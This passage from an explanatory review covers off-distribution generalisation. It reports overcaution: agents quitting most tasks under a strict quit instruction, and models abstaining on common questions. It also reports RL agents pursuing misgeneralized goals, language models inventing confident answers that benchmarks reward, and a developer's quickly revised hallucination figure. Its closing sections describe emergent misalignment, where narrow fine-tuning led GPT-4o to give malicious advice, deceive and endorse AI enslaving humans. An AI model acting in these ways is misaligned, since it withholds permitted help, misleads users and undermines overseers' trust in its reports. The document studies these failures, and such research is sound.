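Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested larger models and several kinds of unfamiliar image. They took CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and fine-tuned versions of it with stronger or weaker simplicity bias. In versions built on ResNet, a standard image network, they replaced ReLU with a curve whose smoothness depends on a setting called β. When β is 1, the curve is ordinary ReLU. Lower values make it smoother and strengthen the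 simplicity bias.

The bias was measured as the change in a model's output when an image's coarse content was altered, divided by the change when its fine detail was altered. For the smaller ResNet, this ratio rose from 1.59 at β = 1 to 2.39 at β = 0.7, so the smoother model (β = 0.7) depended relatively more on coarse content. The table gives that model's accuracy after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

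| Test images | β = 1 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same classes | 90.2% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| Nine kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise | 79.7% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| Pixels altered to cause errors, by a method called PGD | 41.2% | 40.7% | 28.1% | 26.6% |

The strongest bias worked best on the newer photographs and worst against the deliberate alterations. A moderate bias worked best on the corrupted images. Chang and colleagues saw the same contrast in a CLIP model built on a vision transformer, where weakening the bias raised accuracy against PGD attacks from 22% to 33%. They suggest, as earlier work had argued, that resisting such attacks requires a more complex boundary between classes.

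Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs. Both ResNet models did best on average at β = 0.9, a weaker bias than the β = 0.7 that worked best across CIFAR-10 and its newer test sets. The researchers suspect that tiny CIFAR images show most of their content through coarse shapes, while recognizing an animal in a wildlife photograph requires finer detail. The vision transformer, which already had a stronger measured bias than the ResNets, did best on iWildCam when they weakened that bias.

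The averages combine familiar and unfamiliar photographs. For the smaller ResNet, moving from β = 1 to 0.9 raised the score on familiar wildlife photographs from 42.5 to 46.2 but lowered the score on unfamiliar ones from 27.4 to 27.0. For the larger ResNet, the score on unfamiliar photographs rose from 27.5 to 30.9. The evidence that the best strength varies between tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular setting, and a setting that improves average performance may not improve it on unfamiliar inputs.

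## The game agent that ran past the coin

When an image classifier relies on a shortcut, it gives a wrong label, but a game-playing agent that does so can make a long series of skilled moves toward the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. Its agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to it.

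### A coin that was always on the right

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle new levels. In that version the coin is always at the far right, so running to the right-hand end and getting the coin earn the same reward.

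Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The layouts varied too much for an agent to succeed by memorizing routes. For the test, they moved the coin to a random place within reach. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Many of these successes were probably accidental, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. A program that switched randomly among three rightward moves got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind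 it.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents touched the coin more often than that, so they may have had a weak tendency to go for it.

When 2% of the training levels (2,000 in a set of 100,000) had the coin in a random place, agents missed it much less often in the test. Raising that share helped further.

### A familiar skill and the wrong goal

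Langosco and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. They contrast it with capability failure, where the agent no longer does anything sensible.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that partner and kept collecting penalties, even though its input included them. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

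Running right in CoinRun is familiar both because the agent did it throughout training and because it is roughly the average training action. An agent that reverted to this average would behave much like the program that only moves right, and would keep running into monsters. The trained agents still responded to each obstacle, so their behavior was carry-over. It was also a confident error, because they kept applying "go right" where it no longer earned a reward.

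Langosco and colleagues define the failure formally by asking whether an agent's path is more probable for a system that pursues a reward or for one that follows a fixed table of reactions. They tested this on simulated paths through a grid. The method gave a probability above 99.9% that paths leading efficiently to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route.

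The definition also requires low reward in the new setting, but as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it doesn't specify how low. Shah, Varma and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could do the task well after a little further training.

Their definition also covers systems trained without rewards. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the model had to prompt the user for their values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model replied "What's 6?" before giving an answer. The examples were consistent both with asking only for needed values and with always asking at least one question first.

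### Was "go right" the simplest goal?

"Go right" looks simpler than "get the coin" because an agent that runs right doesn't have to find a small object in the image or work out how to reach it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn an unintended goal because its features are simpler or suit the network better. But they didn't measure the simplicity of the two goals separately, as Marty and colleagues did for colors and shapes, so the main evidence that "go right" was simpler is that the agents learned it.

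The coin may also have been hard to notice. It covers few pixels, and in training it was always next to a large wall. These agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. Although the actor and critic shared the part of the network that processes images, the actor had learned "go right" and the critic "be at the wall", which a single ranking of goals by simplicity can't explain.

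The spread of rewards probably explains another of their experiments better. In Keys and Chests, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. "Go to keys" isn't obviously simpler than "go to chests", but in training the agent picked up keys more often than a reward for keys alone would require, and nearly every key led to a reward soon afterward. This explanation fits CoinRun less well, because the agent reaches the coin and the end of the level at the same moment.

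Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes, where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Training with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner helped, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks, which was trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time, and its choice depended partly on how close the cheese was. They found 11 internal channels that tracked the cheese, and they could often redirect the agent by changing a single value in one of them. This network had learned to pursue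 both goals, so we can't predict what it will do in a particular maze by asking which goal was simplest.

It is also hard to say in general which features are simple. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so color mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite in their mazes, where agents trained to reach an object of one color and shape usually generalized by shape. Both experiments used convolutional networks.

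Brown and Young could still predict many of these preferences with a model that gives each feature a salience, estimated from the behavior of trained agents. In a simplified version, suppose shape has a salience of 2 and color has a salience of 1. After training on a red cross, the value of another object depends on the squared salience of the features it shares with that cross. A black cross has 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the red cross's value, and a red ring has 20%.

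When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained on one goal, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in sequence. Values from the first stage often persisted through the second, and reversing the order could change the result, though a version of the model that ignored order predicted almost as well. An agent's goal on unfamiliar inputs is therefore partly predictable, but the prediction relies on the behavior of similar agents and a record of their training. Brown and Young didn't test whether the salient features were simpler by any independent measure.

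### Training on levels that separate the goals

The 2% result suggests fixing the problem by including levels where the intended and unintended goals lead to different places, but designers may not know which levels those are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to find them automatically.

Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and only 1% of levels have the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may well produce that agent. In a deployment where the cheese is always elsewhere, the same agent could lose almost all of its reward.

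*Regret* is the difference between the best score an agent could get on a level and the score it gets. Minimax regret training uses an adversary, a program that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can pick levels where the cheese is far from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its score is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels from the same space. The result holds for an agent that can see the whole level.

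In two of the three games, including one with cheese in a corner, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the two goals called for different behavior in about 10% of the levels. In the third, 1% was enough. An ideal Bayesian learner would need only a handful of clear counterexamples, so a strong prior for "go to the corner" can't be the whole explanation. The agents' behavior may contribute, since an agent that heads for the corner seldom finds cheese elsewhere and so seldom gets the reward that would correct it.

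With cheese in a corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest method, which calculated the best possible score exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000. That calculation requires solving each maze with a separate program, which is rarely possible outside simple games. A more practical method estimates the best score from the agent's past attempts. In a version of Keys and Chests, errors in this estimate made the most flexible adversary do worse than ordinary training.

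The adversary also needs levels that separate the goals. When the training mix contained none, the method worked only if the adversary could create them by editing other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on those levels. Minimax regret therefore changes which situations the agent trains on, but someone still has to build a simulator that can produce such levels and a reward that scores them correctly.

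Armstrong and colleagues did not need rewards in the new levels. Their company's proprietary method, ACE, collects unlabeled images from 50 test levels and uses them to form two hypotheses about what earned the reward in training. A person looks at an example of each and picks the right one. After 100,000 further training steps, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued both hypotheses, without a person choosing between them, reached 65.42%.

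### Asking a mentor for help

An agent that can't be trained on new situations in advance could ask for help when it meets one. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins. When the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that step. The researchers ran each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked equally often.

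In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure of its next action, for example when its most probable action had a low probability. All of these methods did better than no help. But the agent asked mostly after reaching the right-hand wall, where the coin should have been, and rarely when it came across the coin on the way.

Another group used Deep SVDD, a method that learns what training observations look like and flags observations far from them. It did better with the agent's internal representation than with the raw image. But asking at random did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the methods based on uncertainty.

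Asking questions at random helps because some of the questions come early. If the agent spends ten steps near the coin and asks with 10% probability at each step, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of asking at least once during those steps, compared with zero if it saves all its questions for the wall.

Benjamin Plaut, a co-author of the study, has since reported that a simple rule outperformed the elaborate detectors in CoinRun and the maze. The agent asks for help if it hasn't solved a level after a while. This is informative because a competent agent usually finishes a training level quickly. The agents in the original experiments saw only the current image and had no memory, so they couldn't track elapsed time.

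This rule often responds only after the agent has run past the coin, a weakness Trinh and colleagues had criticized in the uncertainty methods. A late response is acceptable in CoinRun if the agent can go back, but it would be little help to a robot that had already knocked something over. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore uses separate detectors for two kinds of failure. One detects erratic movements, which need a quick response, and the other uses video of the robot to assess whether it is making progress on its task.

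### Why a moved coin looks familiar

A detector that works from the agent's internal representation can't use information that the agent has discarded, as with the image networks that lost the look of their source. In training, the agent often saw the middle of a level with no coin in it. If its representation leaves out the coin, the detector can't distinguish a level with a coin in the middle from those familiar scenes.

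Trinh and colleagues found some evidence that the coin was missing from the agent's representation. They trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when to call the mentor. The helper given the raw image called the mentor in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's representation called less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to call near ledges, where the test levels often had coins. Both helpers did far better than any of the detectors, so the detectors had plenty of room to improve.

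Trinh and colleagues conclude that the representation doesn't capture the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because a helper may not use all the information available to it. A more direct test would train a simple classifier to find the coin from the representation. The maze network did track its cheese, so some agents with misgeneralized goals still track the intended one.

Detectors that use the raw image face a different problem, which is that only the coin's position is new. Moving the coin changes few pixels, while backgrounds and layouts vary widely even among training levels. Uncertainty about the next action doesn't help much either, since an agent that has learned to run right shouldn't become less certain when it passes a coin. The image models that learned to abstain by predicting rewards were helped by noise, which weakened their internal signals. Moving a coin may not have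 that effect.

One could instead train a helper to decide when to call an expert. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark covering grid worlds, video games and robotic manipulation, provides a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent for this. The copy makes mistakes in the training environment, so the helper can learn from them without seeing the test environment. But because those mistakes come from too little training, the helper may learn to recognize a lack of skill and still miss a skilled agent pursuing the wrong goal.

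Inspecting the agent before deployment avoids some of these problems. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents that make decisions using a readable tree of yes/no tests. In a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner during training, a person could discover the misgeneralization by reading the tree, but a network with millions of parameters can't be read this way.

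### The case for caution

Plaut argues that better generalization alone can't solve the problem, because some shifts leave the right action undetermined. For example, a robot might learn to make coffee on a counter that only ever held mugs and ingredients, then be deployed where a vase is in the way. The training data is compatible with breaking the vase being bad, good or neutral. A preference for simple rules would favor making coffee as before, whatever the owner thinks of the vase.

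*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a safety version of the two mango rules that gave the same answer for every mango in the market. It coins the word "saferous" to mean safe while some condition of training holds and dangerous once it ends, so every safe training example is also saferous. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

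Plaut concludes that an agent should recognize when it is in an unfamiliar situation and then act cautiously, by asking for help or taking a safe fallback action such as doing nothing. This conclusion is open to several objections.

Plaut agrees that diverse training helps with unfamiliar cases, but argues that nobody can cover every situation in a general setting, partly because the world changes after training ends. The coffee robot's designers could add vases to the training data and then have the same problem with another object.

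Another objection is that people can't supervise large numbers of agents. Plaut answers that agents should request supervision only when they need it, so that one person could oversee many. He and his colleagues have also designed an algorithm whose performance provably approaches its mentor's while the rate at which it asks questions falls toward zero. He accepts that asking may become impractical if there are too many agents per supervisor, but argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. Because commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway, he also studies agents that act cautiously without help.

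Caution can also make an agent useless. Shah, Varma and colleagues discuss keeping many functions that fit the training data and deferring to people when they disagree. If the agent acts only when all the functions agree, it may hardly ever act, because at least one will differ from the rest in almost any new situation. If it averages them instead, the result depends heavily on the prior, so a strong preference for simple functions could make the agent as confident as it was originally. Plaut's approach loses some performance because it prioritizes avoiding harmful errors over earning rewards.

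A more basic worry is that an agent with bad goals might hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut agrees that it probably would. He intends his approach as part of training, to produce an agent that is unsure of its true objective and so has a reason to ask. He doesn't present it as a way to catch an agent that is already misaligned.

The CoinRun results suggest that noticing the change may be the hardest problem, because an agent can act cautiously only if something alerts it. Plaut calls detecting such subtle shifts a major open problem. Until someone solves it, a cautious agent may have to rely on outside signals such as elapsed time, or on a general instruction to stop when it can't rule out harm. Plaut and his colleagues have tried such an instruction with language-model agents.

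## What language models say when they do not know

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents act more safely when their instructions let them quit. The agents worked on 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The users' requests were harmless but left out something important. In one example, a user wants to give Alice Smith delivery access, and the agent can't be sure which person that is.

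Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Just telling the agents that they could quit raised average safety by 0.17 across 12 models. A stricter instruction, to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

These averages combine very different results. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under the stricter instruction, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. The overall loss was smaller because most of the open-weight models rarely quit and became slightly more helpful. Every task was risky by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agents would abandon safe ones.

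Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the first instruction to a "compulsion to act". Similarly, when language models lack the fact needed to answer a question, they often give a plausible but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination.

### Lists with too few true answers

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that no model could complete correctly. In one set of 95 questions, each prompt began a list, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". The rings have only five colors, so any others a model lists must be wrong. In another set, they replaced the subjects of real questions with invented ones, such as a manga artist named Haru Tanemura, so that no answer could be correct.

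They then sorted the items in each list into correct answers, repetitions and inventions. Weaker models mostly repeated earlier items, while stronger ones invented plausible new ones. For the made-up subjects, inventions rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger models. A model with 6.9 billion parameters changed in the same way during training, mostly repeating itself at first and later giving more correct answers and more inventions. Further training to follow instructions also usually reduced repetition and increased invention.

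The order also appeared in reverse within single lists. Models usually gave correct answers first, then inventions, and finally repetitions.

Repeating an earlier item is about the simplest way to continue a list, while inventing a manga title requires having learned what such titles look like. As the models improved, their fallback shifted from repeating items to inventing them, which is more complex and harder for a reader to notice.

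Models are more likely to invent items when asked for 25, but they also did so when Ivgi and colleagues left out the number. Larger models in the Pythia family still repeated less than smaller ones (9.7 items on average, against 16.4) and invented more (6.2, against 2.9). When words were chosen more randomly, models repeated less but invented more. Nearly all the instruction-trained models invented even more when told to list only facts they were sure of.

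Llama 3 70B was a partial exception because its instruction-trained version often stopped early or changed the topic. Ivgi and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 and left open whether more training on human preferences could teach models to abstain.

### How fine-tuning sets the fallback

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested an explanation for which fallback a model adopts. Suppose a pretrained model has learned nothing about an obscure film, and a fine-tuning example gives the name of its director. The model has nothing to connect the name to, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such examples have. The best response that ignores the question is a "blind guess",

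P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i),

where the sum covers only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, and s_i is the target answer or reward rule for example i. This is the OCS calculated on the unfamiliar part of the fine-tuning data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues proposed that models learn this guess during fine-tuning and fall back on it when they later meet unfamiliar questions.

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. To measure how unfamiliar a trivia question was, they had the pretrained model answer it 12 times and counted the wrong answers. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the pretrained model gave to the correct answer.

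In one multiple-choice experiment, the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached 25% for each letter. In a second version, half the unfamiliar training questions had the answer B and half had C, and the predictions approached 50% each for B and C. The familiar training questions had evenly spread answers in both versions.

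For trivia questions, the researchers compared three sets of labels:

- With the true answer on every example, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples, it increasingly answered "I don't know" instead, while still answering most familiar questions correctly.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels, but not tied to unfamiliar examples, its behavior no longer depended on how familiar a question was.

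The third set shows that the model learned when to abstain because the labels matched the limits of its own knowledge, not just because of how many labels there were. Fine-tuning on accurate answers can therefore teach a model to make things up if the answers contain facts it hasn't learned.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess on a four-way question averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was the better choice, and models increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. They increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

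The method is harder to apply to long answers, because someone would have to rewrite each one to leave out only the unfamiliar parts. Developers often use a *reward model* instead, a second model that scores the first one's answers during reinforcement learning. But a reward model has fallbacks too. If the unfamiliar claims in its training data were mostly true, it will tend to give high scores to other unfamiliar claims.

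Kang, Wallace and colleagues therefore trained one reward model on text from GPT-3.5 and another on text from Llama 2 7B, the pretrained model they had built both reward models from. Claims unfamiliar to the second reward model were also unfamiliar to the model that wrote them, so they were mostly false and received low scores. The table gives the share of claims in the final models' answers that were true.

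| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reward model trained on GPT-3.5 text | Reward model trained on Llama 2 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the last method produced far fewer false claims and at least as many true ones. These experiments used one fairly small model. The explanation covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, and Kang, Wallace and colleagues leave partly familiar ones, which are common in practice, as an open problem.

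### Why training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented answers to both pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, so its output comes to resemble that text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no factual errors but would predict text very badly.

A model can learn facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, only if they appear in its training data. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. By a standard statistical estimate, due to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people not in the set. A model that imitates the text will also produce statements about such people, and only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person. Kalai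 and colleagues proved that the error rate on such facts is at least about the share that appear exactly once, here 20%. The result holds even if the training data contains no errors, but it assumes that the model is calibrated, in a weak sense that pretraining encourages.

Later training could correct this, but accuracy scores reward guessing. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets about 64 right and 36 wrong, which earns a higher accuracy score than abstaining and getting 60 right and none wrong. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

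A follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although over three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

They propose stating the penalty for errors in each test question. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points. When the prompts included the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, since it could guess when errors carried no penalty and abstain when they did.

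The evidence that benchmarks cause hallucinations is indirect. Developers don't usually train directly on benchmark scores, but they do use them to choose among models and methods. Human preferences may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference.

### Confidence before and after post-training

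Developers usually follow pretraining with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, together known as post-training. Earlier studies found that pretrained models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In OpenAI's data, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterward. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, found that pretrained models can also be well calibrated on open-ended questions when confidence is measured by how often repeated answers have the same meaning.

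*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 post-trained models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the others.

But the models' confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that is always 90% confident when right and 80% confident when wrong is badly calibrated, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Plaut and colleagues measured this separation with AUC, where 50% is chance. AUC was 57% for Llama 2 7B, 82% for Llama 3 70B and 86% for GPT-4 Turbo. More accurate models generally had higher AUCs.

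This allows abstention without retraining. The researchers used 20 labeled questions to choose a confidence threshold for each model, and counted any answer below it as an abstention. With 1 point for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 per 100 questions. The threshold worked much worse on a set of deliberately ambiguous-looking sentences, where confidence was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors.

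The chat format adds to the overconfidence. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user gives the same answer.

### Abstention in recent models

Jung and Gonen (2026) built *PhantomBench*, the largest test of this kind, with 62,411 invented concepts. They recombined parts of real names to make terms such as "levamisole dermatitis" and events such as the "Delta Air train crash", then removed any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They counted every response that didn't abstain as a hallucination. The table shows how often some of the 23 models hallucinated on invented terms.

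| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what the term means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |

The model's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely accepted an invented term when asked whether it existed, but explained such terms 42% of the time when the question assumed they were real. The model often had the information it needed to abstain, but that information didn't determine its answer.

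Model size had a less regular effect than in the experiments by Ivgi and colleagues. In the Qwen 3 family, abstention generally improved up to 14 billion parameters but got worse at 32 billion. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma invented answers about medical terms much less often than the general version (47% versus 90%). However, a legal version of Mistral invented answers about legal terms more often than the general version (90% versus 64%).

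A high abstention rate can also mean that a model abstains too readily. The models that did best on invented concepts tended to abstain more on common real ones. The researchers checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 17% contained false information about something else.

Users seldom ask about invented terms, but they do ask about rare ones. Across models and question types, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real concepts, but only at 0.31 with abstention on common ones. Jung and Gonen tested the models without web search, which they found often helps chat products recognize that a concept doesn't exist.

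The strongest models have improved quickly on hard factual questions. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. A score of zero means that a model gave as many right answers as wrong ones. In November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. In a more recent ranking on the firm's *AA-Omniscience* page, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

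Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, its score of 46 means that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined at most 10%. So even this model gave wrong answers at least twice as often as it abstained. In an earlier ranking, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. It is a very small model that presumably declined almost every question it couldn't answer.

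Developers' own figures can look much better, but they depend heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance.

### A familiar form with invented content

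When a model invents an answer, it often reverts to a familiar form. In the trivia experiment, fine-tuning determined whether a model responded to unfamiliar questions with a specific answer or with "I don't know". But the content of the answer usually depends on the question, which it wouldn't under full reversion. When Jung and Gonen asked where the Delta Air train crash took place, Gemma 3 12B described a "North Tarrytown train disaster" in New York. Llama 2 7B, after ordinary fine-tuning on plots, described the puppet series *Sam and Friends* as the story of a small yellow dog named Sam. Both models built an answer of the right type from words in the question, carrying over a method that works for real accidents and well-known films.

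Whether a wrong answer is also a confident one depends on how we measure confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. None of the replies expressed doubt, but the variation suggests that the model had spread its probability over many dates. A well-calibrated pretrained model could do the same, because it can give every date a low probability and still state whichever one it samples. Post-training can then make the probabilities themselves overconfident.

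This variation can help detect invented answers. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues had four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so their accuracy fell. The method can't catch a model that invents the same answer both times.

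Simplicity bias alone doesn't explain which fallback a model learns. "Answer 'I don't know' to anything unfamiliar" is a shorter rule than a rule for inventing a suitable date, name or plot, provided the model can already recognize what is unfamiliar. Llama 2 7B learned to abstain when the fine-tuning labels supported it. When the labels were specific facts, abstaining had a high loss, and the model learned to give specific answers even when it had no basis for them.

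## When narrow fine-tuning changes behavior elsewhere

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects that the new examples don't cover, which makes it harder to say what is familiar to the model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on 200 questions about taxes and trade, and a user then asks it about parenting. That question is off-distribution relative to the 200 examples, but pretraining covered parenting at length, and post-training had already given the chatbot a way of answering such questions.

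The chatbot could answer as it did before the company fine-tuned it, or it could carry over something it learned from the tax questions. The 200 examples are compatible with both. In both cases the answer still depends on the question, so neither is a reversion to a constant output.

### Insecure code and dry economics

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. On a broad range of prompts unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model could give malicious advice, act deceptively or assert that AI should enslave humans.

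When Betley and colleagues changed the dataset to give the insecure code a benign purpose, such as a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear, so insecure code alone did not cause it. The misalignment seems to have depended on what the code implied about its writer, who in the original dataset was harming an unsuspecting user. The fine-tuned models also behaved differently from "jailbroken" models, which accept harmful requests, so the training did more than remove a habit of refusing.

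Data that looks harmless can have broad effects too. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions. The answers leaned right in one version, leaned left in another and were balanced in a third. All the answers were dry, factually defensible and limited to economics, and all three datasets passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

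They then tested the models on other subjects and had GPT-4.1 score the political lean of each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift on a prompt is the average score after fine-tuning minus the average score before it. Averaged over subjects outside economics, the left-leaning model moved 0.168 to the left and the right-leaning model moved 0.186 to the right. Judges from three other model families gave nearly the same results. The models' scores on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

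Practical business questions about topics such as revenue forecasts and pricing produced about three quarters of the effect. Workplace advice that explained individual complaints in structural terms moved the model 0.152 to the left, almost as far as the left-leaning economics answers. Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right, so a balanced dataset can still shift a model that started from a different position.

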